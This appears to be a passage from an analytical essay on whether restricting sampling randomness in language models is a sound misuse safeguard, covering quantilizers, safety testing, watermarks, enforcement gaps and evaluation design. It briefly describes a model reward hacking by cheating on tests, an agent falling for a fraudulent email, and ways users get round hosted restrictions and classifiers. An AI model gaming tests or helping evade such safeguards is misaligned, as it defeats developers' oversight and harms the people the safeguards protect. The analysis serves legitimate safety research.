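A decoding restriction that made dangerous outputs harder to get could still do more harm than good if it created new dangers. The second half of premise 4 assumes that it doesn't. One objection to this assumption comes from the theory of AI agents, where choosing partly at random can be safer than always choosing the top-ranked option.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

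An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is dangerous if the score leaves out something people care about and the highest-scoring actions exploit that omission. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. That goal includes no penalty for trades that accidentally cause a crash.

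In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction *q* of the distribution's total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

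Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total trusted probability of *q*, so making them add up to 1 means dividing each by *q*. Every other action gets 0. No action can therefore have a probability above D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

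The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds no matter how harm is spread over the actions, so nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful.

Suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely trades. One of them would cause a crash costing $1 million, and that trade has the highest score.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the crash | Expected harm |
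|---|---|---|
| At random from the trusted distribution | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | $1 million |

This is the worst case. If the harmful trade ranked 500th, neither the two quantilizers nor the agent that always takes the highest score would ever choose it.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, an agent trained to maximise its score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three tasks. But they clearly beat simple imitation of human players only in the hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

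Carey also proved that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden effects can be good without limit as well as bad. Very good and very bad actions may then cancel out, so that the trusted distribution looks harmless on average even though its top fraction contains mostly the bad ones. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

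### Whether greedy decoding is maximisation

Greedy decoding takes the top-ranked option every time, as do the maximisers that quantilizers are meant to replace, but it ranks tokens by probability rather than by how well they serve a goal. It therefore picks the most ordinary token in its context, while a maximiser may choose an action that no person would ever take because that action scores best. Maximisers are dangerous when their top-ranked options exploit a flaw in the goal, and there is no general reason to expect this of the top-ranked tokens in greedy decoding.

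The comparison works better for models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more probable. Suppose a programming model earns reward by passing tests and can sometimes pass them by cheating. Greedy decoding will make it cheat every time if training has made cheating its most likely choice, and will remove the cheating otherwise.

Top-p sampling resembles a quantilizer more closely. The tokens it keeps have a total probability of at least *p*, so it multiplies the probability of any token by at most 1/p, or about 1.11 when p = 0.9. These factors multiply across tokens, so a particular 50-token response could become up to 194 times as likely. The same problem arises when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. With q = 0.125, a quantilizer that makes two decisions separately can make a harmful pair of actions up to 64 times as likely, compared with at most 8 times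 if it ranks whole pairs.

Sampling many responses and keeping the best is a real form of optimisation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes it as a natural way to build a quantilizer from a language model. Choosing the best of N samples makes any given output at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. This is the same arithmetic as the *kp* bound on repeated attempts. The post concludes that the method becomes more dangerous about as fast as it becomes more powerful, and that it is safe only if the model's ordinary outputs are safe.

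In a search with a checker, randomness supplies the options to select from. Full greedy decoding would remove those options unless the user found another source of variety, such as different prompts. So the argument from optimisation is a poor objection to greedy decoding in an ordinary chatbot, and for users who run such searches, it may even slightly support the restriction.

### What a single test run misses

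A better objection is that developers who test a model with greedy decoding and then release it with random sampling will miss any dangerous response that greedy decoding doesn't produce. Joshi and colleagues call the result an illusion of robustness.

The tests used standard collections of harmful requests, some direct and others framed as fiction or role-play. They compared one greedy response to each request with a set of random samples drawn at T = 0.7 or 1.0 with top-p at 0.9. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful response under greedy decoding, and the percentage that produced at least one harmful response in eight random samples. The last column gives the share of the latter requests whose greedy response was not harmful.

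| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Difference | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 75 | 15 | 20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52 | 70 | 18 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 55 | 25 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 45 | 26 | 58 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13 | 40 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 32 | 26 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3 | 28 | 25 | 89 |

These figures need some caution because it is unclear how many are measurements. The caption to the results mentions "our simulations", and another table, on reasoning, includes the phrase "simulated values". The discussion also describes both the DeepSeek model and Phi-2 as high risk under both methods, though the table gives DeepSeek the lowest risk under both. The direction of the effect is still credible, because Larsen and Howard's group found the same direction by sampling responses from real models.

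In the table, the share of failures that greedy decoding misses rises from 20% to 89%, mostly because visible failures fall. Joshi and colleagues conclude that more of the risk is hidden in more capable models, but the difference between the two tests is almost constant for the last five models, and the total failure rate falls from 75% to 28%. The models that looked safest under greedy decoding were also the safest under sampling.

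Their remedy is to test with several samples per request, usually 4 to 16. That would be an improvement, but if a model gives a dangerous response to a request 1% of the time, 16 samples will still miss it 85% of the time.

Supporters of decoding restrictions can reasonably reply that the blind spot comes from testing with one setting and releasing with another. If the public service also uses greedy decoding, a greedy test examines exactly the responses that users will receive for the tested requests. The table would then be evidence for premise 1, since the DeepSeek model would fail on 3% of requests and repeating them would not help.

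Testing a model at the public setting is enough only while that setting stays in place and users send the requests that the testers tried. A careful developer would therefore test at T = 1 whatever setting the public gets, and the restriction doesn't prevent this. But it does hinder outside researchers, who often have access only to the public settings. They could no longer estimate the probability of a dangerous answer at T = 1, or notice when the model only just refuses a request.

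### Failures that repeat

Joshi and colleagues also warn that deterministic decoding makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. Anyone who has the prompt can then pass it on to others.

A prompt that works under greedy decoding works every time. This hardly matters for a persistent user, because a prompt that often works under sampling needs only a few attempts. It matters more when many copies of a model act on the same input and get no second attempt. Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same agent to read their email, and all receive the same fraudulent message. If the agent falls for such messages 10% of the time under sampling, about 100 companies lose money. Under greedy decoding, either all of them do or none do. The average over many messages might be the same, but 1,000 failures on one morning could be much harder to deal with than 100 failures on each of ten mornings.

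In practice, the companies' agents would have different instructions and earlier messages in their prompts, so their greedy responses would not all match. Agents are most likely to fail at the same time when many customers use a standard product with few changes.

Repeatability also helps engineers fix faults. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, they need 100 runs on average to see it again. After a repair, they need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Under ideal greedy decoding, one run reproduces the failure, and one more after the repair shows whether that prompt still causes it. The second run is weaker evidence than it seems, because the repair may only have moved the bad response from first to second in the model's ranking.

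Joshi and colleagues accept that some work needs exact replay, even though they say in their paper's title that deterministic inference "kills". Such work includes regression testing (rerunning old tests after each change to a system) and forensic analysis of past behaviour. An investigator trying to learn why an agent deleted a company's files, for example, would benefit from being able to rerun the episode.

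Exact replay does not require greedy decoding, though. A provider that records the seed and settings, and keeps the arithmetic fixed, can reproduce a randomly sampled response token by token. Testers could record 1,000 seeds to make a test repeatable and still see the model's rarer responses. Joshi and colleagues recommend fixed seeds for evaluation. They mainly object to judging a model by one response, but their wording conflates that habit with determinism. The need for audits is therefore a weak reason to restrict sampling, though a good one to make it repeatable.

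### Watermarks that need random choices

Besides varying a model's output, random sampling lets providers mark text so that software can later recognise it as AI-generated. This could help expose fake reviews or propaganda. As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*, the EU's AI Act has required such marking since August 2, 2026. Google has marked Gemini's text with a method called SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude.

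The watermarking method replaces the usual source of randomness with one that depends on a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can check a record of the game against them.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes a system that computes a new seed for each token from a key and the preceding text. The system then chooses the token by a tournament. In the simplest form, it draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, uses the seed to assign every token in the vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, and picks the candidate with the higher number. A detector with the key recomputes these numbers and averages them over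 the text. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

If both candidates are the same token, the key has nothing to decide. The winner's number then averages 1/2, compared with 2/3 when the candidates differ. The two draws match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token *i*, so the average rises above 0.5 by

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

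The table applies this to a text in which every choice has the same probabilities as "jam", "butter" and "honey" in the breakfast example. It assumes the software applies the temperature before the keyed choice, as in a related method described in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). The last column gives the length at which the average would typically be four standard errors above 0.5, a level that unmarked text would reach about once in 30,000 tries.

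| Temperature | Rise in the average | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | about 870 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | about 270,000 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | no length is enough |

The real SynthID method runs many tournament rounds for each token, so it needs less text than this. More rounds don't help under greedy decoding, because every candidate is the same token. *MirrorMark* (2026) confirms that SynthID draws all its candidates from the model's distribution before the tournament begins.

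Watermarking works less well when a model has few real choices, as in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and found that detection of watermarked code was close to chance. Anthropic likewise says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, and that the watermark has no effect where only one word is right.

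Changing the sampling settings may also affect the mark in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned in November that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the mark when a request sets the temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives this warning for no other model. Neither page gives a reason. The cause could be the loss of random choices or the way the software handles custom settings. Some newer models avoid the problem by not letting users choose these settings. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, can reject a request that includes any of the three.

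Reducing randomness can also disrupt watermark detection. According to *TextSeal* (2026), the detector originally proposed for SynthID-Text learns from examples of watermarked text, and changing the decoding rule invalidates what it has learned. A provider that lowered the temperature would have to retrain the detector.

The best objection is that some watermarks survive greedy decoding. An older kind uses the key to select favoured tokens from the vocabulary and adds a fixed amount to each one's score. In the breakfast example, "jam" has a score of 2 and "butter" a score of 1. If "butter" is a favoured token and the watermark adds 1.5, its score becomes 2.5 and greedy decoding picks it. A detector can then count the favoured tokens. But this method changes the model's word probabilities, so it can make the text slightly worse, whereas SynthID-Text can leave the probabilities of any single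 response unchanged.

Losing the watermark would also matter less with determined propagandists than with careless ones. Rewording a text removes the watermark, though light editing mostly does not.

### The costs for a hosted service

For a company that runs a general chatbot, losing or weakening the watermark is probably the most certain of these harms. Greedy decoding would weaken or remove a SynthID-style watermark in every response, and the company would still be legally required to mark its text. It could switch to a watermark that changes the model's token scores, but this would somewhat reduce the quality of the text.

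The loss of outside testing seems more serious to me than the optimisation argument, but a provider could largely prevent it by giving approved researchers access to ordinary sampling.

 

Simultaneous failures would become a larger concern as more customers run the same agent with little supervision. In that case, the provider could restrict randomness in the chatbot but keep some in the agent.

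Milder restrictions would reduce most of these problems. With top-p at 0.9, for example, a model still has many choices in ordinary prose, so the watermark and the outside tests would keep much of their value. But a user who repeats a request would also still get varied answers.

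## Who can enforce a decoding restriction, and what it must show

Premise 4 also assumes that a provider can enforce the restriction. A provider can do this with a model it hosts, because its own software picks each token, but not with a model that someone else runs.

### What providers enforce now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stopped accepting custom sampling settings on some of their newest models. Anthropic made the change with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to its *Migration guide*, requests to that model or later ones fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The guide gives no reason for the change. It recommends steering the model with prompts instead, and tells customers who used temperature 0 to get repeatable answers that this setting "never guaranteed identical outputs".

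OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* allows a custom temperature or top-p only when the user turns reasoning off, and any other request that includes these settings returns an error. *Using GPT-6* keeps this rule. Users of GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can therefore change the sampling by turning reasoning off, but users of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, because those models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. Neither guide explains the rule. The fixed temperature appears to be 1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried 0.1 with one of the smaller GPT-5 models quotes an error message saying that only the default of 1 works.

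Google (2026) deprecated the three settings on July 21, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Those two models ignore custom values, and Google says that future generations will return an error. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google tells customers to remove the settings from their requests. Google didn't explain the decision in the July notice. Its earlier advice for Gemini 3 comes closest to an explanation, and that advice was about quality, not misuse. Google said that it had optimised the models' reasoning for the default temperature of 1.0 and that lower values could cause looping.

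None of these rules is a decoding restriction in the sense used here, because they hold randomness at the default rather than reducing it. A user who sends the same request to GPT-6 Astra 100 times still gets 100 random draws. The rules also prevent a cautious customer from choosing greedy decoding for their own product. They are not evidence that the companies consider low randomness safer, and Google's advice suggests that Google would be reluctant to lower randomness.

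They show that a provider can impose one sampling rule on every customer of a model. The same mechanism could hold the temperature at 0 as easily as at 1, so the technical part of premise 4 is true for a hosted model.

### Gaps in a hosted restriction

Providers have also removed some other ways to get varied outputs. Anthropic and Google now reject requests in which the user writes the beginning of the model's response, and OpenAI no longer returns token probabilities when a model reasons. Without these features, a user can't easily branch at the first token the way Wang and Zhou did.

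Users still control the prompt and some settings that have nothing to do with sampling. Claude Opus 5, for example, has five levels of "effort", which control how much it reasons before it answers. Under greedy decoding, each level might produce a different response to the same prompt. A user could also switch between models. Four models with five levels each would produce up to 20 different responses to one prompt, although the weaker models would contribute less.

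If a decoding restriction covers only the newest models, users may be able to change the sampling settings on older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, still accepts a custom temperature. This matters little if the older model can't do the dangerous task, but a provider would have to check that before exempting it.

A restriction can also fail to cover every way of accessing a model. In *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users noticed that the controls had disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One said that developers could still change the values by sending requests from their own software. Large providers also sell the same model through several cloud companies, and the rules sometimes differ. For example, according to Anthropic, some Claude models accept an older tool for operating a computer only on Amazon's service.

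Ignoring a setting, unlike rejecting it with an error, can mislead outside researchers. If they set Gemini 3.6 Flash to temperature 0, they receive ordinary random samples and no error message. If they haven't read Google Cloud's warning that the model ignores custom values, they may publish the results as the product of greedy decoding.

### Open-weight and stolen models

The developer of an open-weight model can recommend a temperature but cannot enforce it. One person in the Google forum thread notes the same thing from the customer's side, that Google's open-weight Gemma models offer the most customisation.

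Building low randomness into the parameters does not work either, at least in its simplest form. Suppose a developer alters the last layer of a model so that every token score comes out ten times as large. The probability of token *i* is then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{10z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{10z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 the altered model behaves as the original did at T = 0.1. In the breakfast example, "jam" would have a probability of 99.995%, so the model's output would seem almost deterministic. But setting T = 10 reverses the change, and "jam", "butter" and "honey" return to their original 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A developer could instead train the model to give certain responses almost no probability at any ordinary temperature, but that changes the model itself and is closer to unlearning.

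Theft of a model has the same effect as an open release. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, lists model theft and the removal of guardrails among the sources of large-scale risk. It describes one threat as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation. If such a group obtained a model's parameters, the sampling rule would be one of the first things it could change. A developer should therefore not count a decoding restriction as a safeguard in any scenario that involves theft.

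If an open-weight model can do a dangerous task, users blocked by a restriction on a hosted model can switch to the open-weight one. The restriction is therefore useful only for tasks that no freely available model can do well enough.

### How other safeguards compare

A provider that wants to prevent misuse has several alternatives. The table compares them in principle.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Who could get round it | Cost to legitimate users |
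|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding restriction | Variety of responses to one prompt | Users who vary the prompt; anyone with the parameters | Less variety and possible loops, for everyone |
| Limit on attempts | Number of tries per account | Groups with many accounts; anyone with the parameters | Delays for heavy users |
| Account enforcement | Who can keep using the service | People who return under another name or escape notice; anyone with the parameters | Mistaken bans, less privacy |
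| Request and output classifiers | Text on listed subjects | Users whose text the classifier misjudges; anyone with the parameters | Mistaken refusals, mostly close to those subjects |
| Verified access | Who can use the strongest version | Impostors; staff of approved organisations | Applications, and exclusion of some honest users |
| Removal of knowledge | What the model can recall | People able to sample many responses, retrain the model or supply the missing facts | Worse answers on related subjects |

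Of the six measures, only removal of knowledge stays with the parameters when someone copies them. The other five depend on the provider's control of the service. Removal is imperfect, however, since Reisizadeh and colleagues found that random sampling could recover answers that unlearned models did not give under greedy decoding.

A decoding restriction and a limit on attempts have a similar effect on a user who only repeats a prompt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a decoding restriction that lowers that chance tenfold cuts the chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts from 63% to about 10%. Limiting the user to 100 attempts has the same effect. But the limit affects only people who send many requests, while the restriction changes everyone's answers.

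A decoding restriction and a limit on attempts could also work together. With a 0.01% chance per attempt and a limit of 100 attempts, the user's overall chance of success falls to about 1%. The best argument for a decoding restriction is probably that it can be one of several layers that each make success less likely. This combination fails if the user finds a prompt for which the dangerous answer is the model's greedy response, because the first attempt then produces it. The limit on attempts is also less effective if the user can open more accounts.

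Limits on attempts seem to be meant for purposes other than stopping attackers. Anthropic raised them for its developer platform in June 2026 without lowering any customer's limit. A business that processes thousands of documents a day needs a high limit, so the provider can't easily set one low enough to stop a patient attacker.

Unlike a decoding restriction, a classifier can target particular subjects. It is a separate program, usually another model, that judges whether a text is dangerous. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its responses as the model writes them. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. The classifier would block about 100 harmless requests, whereas a decoding restriction would change how the model answers all 100,000.

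How often real classifiers make such mistakes depends on the subject. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biology. It did not resume charging for early refusals in its other categories, including cybersecurity. This suggests that harmless security questions trigger the classifiers more often, probably because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things.

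A classifier also checks each response regardless of how the user obtained it. A user who rewords a prompt or runs it 1,000 times still has to get each dangerous response past the classifier. But its errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misses 1% of dangerous responses because they use an unusual vocabulary, a user who discovers that vocabulary may get past it every time.

Account enforcement lets a provider act on patterns that emerge over time and aren't visible in any single request. But many people reach a model through another company's product, so banning that company's account may cut off innocent customers. Since October, companies that resell Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so Anthropic can restrict or ban just that customer.

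Honest users who need answers that look dangerous can sometimes get an exemption. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, and it offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that it has verified. A provider could also exempt approved users from a decoding restriction, which would help researchers and security teams. It would not help the much larger number of people who want varied stories or several attempts at a proof, because no one would expect them to apply for an exemption.

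### What official guidance asks of evaluators

Official guidance on testing mostly asks developers to find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most from it. Researchers call this elicitation, and the *Code of Practice* defines it as systematic technical work to enhance a model's capabilities and tendencies, so that an evaluation can measure the full range people can probably attain. If a model does better with random sampling, testing it only with greedy decoding would not meet this definition.

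The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce for such models since August 2, 2026. For companies that sign it, the code affects decoding restrictions in two ways.

The first concerns which version to test. In the code's provisions on risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A developer who restricts the public version would still have to assess an unrestricted one.

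*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which also sets how much effort evaluation requires: the methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. The examples include changing the amount of computation, rate limits, prompts and tools, and training the model further. The code lists ways to show that results are sound, such as large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, and repeated runs with prompts and safeguards of different strengths.

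Government evaluators take a similar approach. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK's AISI and a centre at the US standards agency NIST, warns that default settings may hide some of a model's abilities. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten long runs at each simulated attack. Performance was still rising at the token limit, so even this test may have understated the model's ability.

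Some developers' own reports have used fewer attempts. A 2025 Future of Life Institute comparison of eight developers noted examples of pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testing five attempts is better than testing one, but it is a poor guide to what a persistent user could achieve. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, its pass@5 is 4.9%, while a user with 500 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

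### What a developer should show

A developer who wants to count a decoding restriction as a safeguard should first test the same model with and without it. Because the restriction can affect ability and refusals in opposite ways, the developer should run both tests on the public model and on a version that seldom refuses. Tests on the public model show what users would get today, while tests on the other version show whether the restriction would still help after someone found a way around the refusals.

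The tests also need enough tasks. The drop that Shao and colleagues saw under tight top-p settings came from only 50 hacking challenges. With one attempt per task, a developer would need about 320 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of about that size, from 76% to 66%. Making several attempts at each task and comparing results task by task would reduce this number, but few good collections of dangerous tasks are even that large.

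Results should cover several budgets, up to what a serious attacker could afford. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so a 5,000-token response costs ten cents, excluding the prompt. At that price, $1,000 buys 10,000 attempts and $1 million buys ten million. No developer will run ten million attempts at every task, but 10,000 failed attempts would not rule out a success rate as high as 0.03%, at which someone with $1 million could expect 3,000 successes. The developer would have to estimate results at larger budgets from the trend at smaller ones, and report how uncertain the estimate is.

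Every budget should include varied inputs, because a determined user will not send the same prompt thousands of times under greedy decoding. The developer could use rewordings, different plans, and plans built on the results of earlier attempts. It should also let the evaluators try any other setting that the public can change. A fair test compares a user's best strategy under the restriction with their best strategy without it.

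The checker has to suit the danger. For a program that breaks into a computer, an automatic test is realistic because attackers have one too. For laboratory instructions, a panel of expert biologists picking the best of 100 answers would overstate what a novice could achieve alone, while a majority vote might understate what a trained biologist could do. Reporting results for both kinds of user would be more informative than reporting one, especially since a restriction may hinder the novice much more.

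Finally, the developer should run some of the tests through ordinary accounts, with the same limits and classifiers as the public version. This would reveal gaps like the one users reported for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It would also show how much the restriction adds to the other safeguards. If a classifier already blocks nearly all the dangerous responses that greedy decoding would remove, the restriction adds very little.

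### A claim that fails one test

Suppose a developer tests a hosted model on 200 hacking challenges, with 100 attempts at each, and announces that greedy decoding cuts the share solved from 70% to 31%. The developer tested the same model with and without the restriction, tried several limits on the number of attempts, used the challenges' own automatic checker, and sent every request through the public service.

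But every attempt at a challenge used the same prompt. An outside evaluator repeats the test with a different plan for each attempt and gets the results below. All the figures are invented.

| Attempts per challenge | Random sampling, same prompt | Random sampling, varied prompts | Greedy, same prompt | Greedy, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 52% | 55% | 31% | 47% |
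| 100 | 70% | 76% | 31% | 64% |

The developer's figures are accurate, but they describe a user who keeps resending the same prompt even when it can't produce anything new. A user who varies the prompts solves 76% of the challenges without the restriction and 64% with it. This 12-point gap on 200 challenges is unlikely to be due to chance, so the restriction has some effect, but the gap is less than a third of the 39 points the developer announced.

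The difference in cost may be easier to judge. If success under greedy decoding keeps rising by 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, as it did between 10 and 100 attempts, a user would need about 30 attempts to reach the 55% that random sampling reaches in 10, and about 500 to reach the 76% that it reaches in 100. The developer could reasonably claim that the restriction makes these challenges three to five times as expensive for a user who varies the prompts. At ten cents per attempt, the cost per challenge would rise from $1 to $3 for 55% success and from $10 to $50 for 76%.
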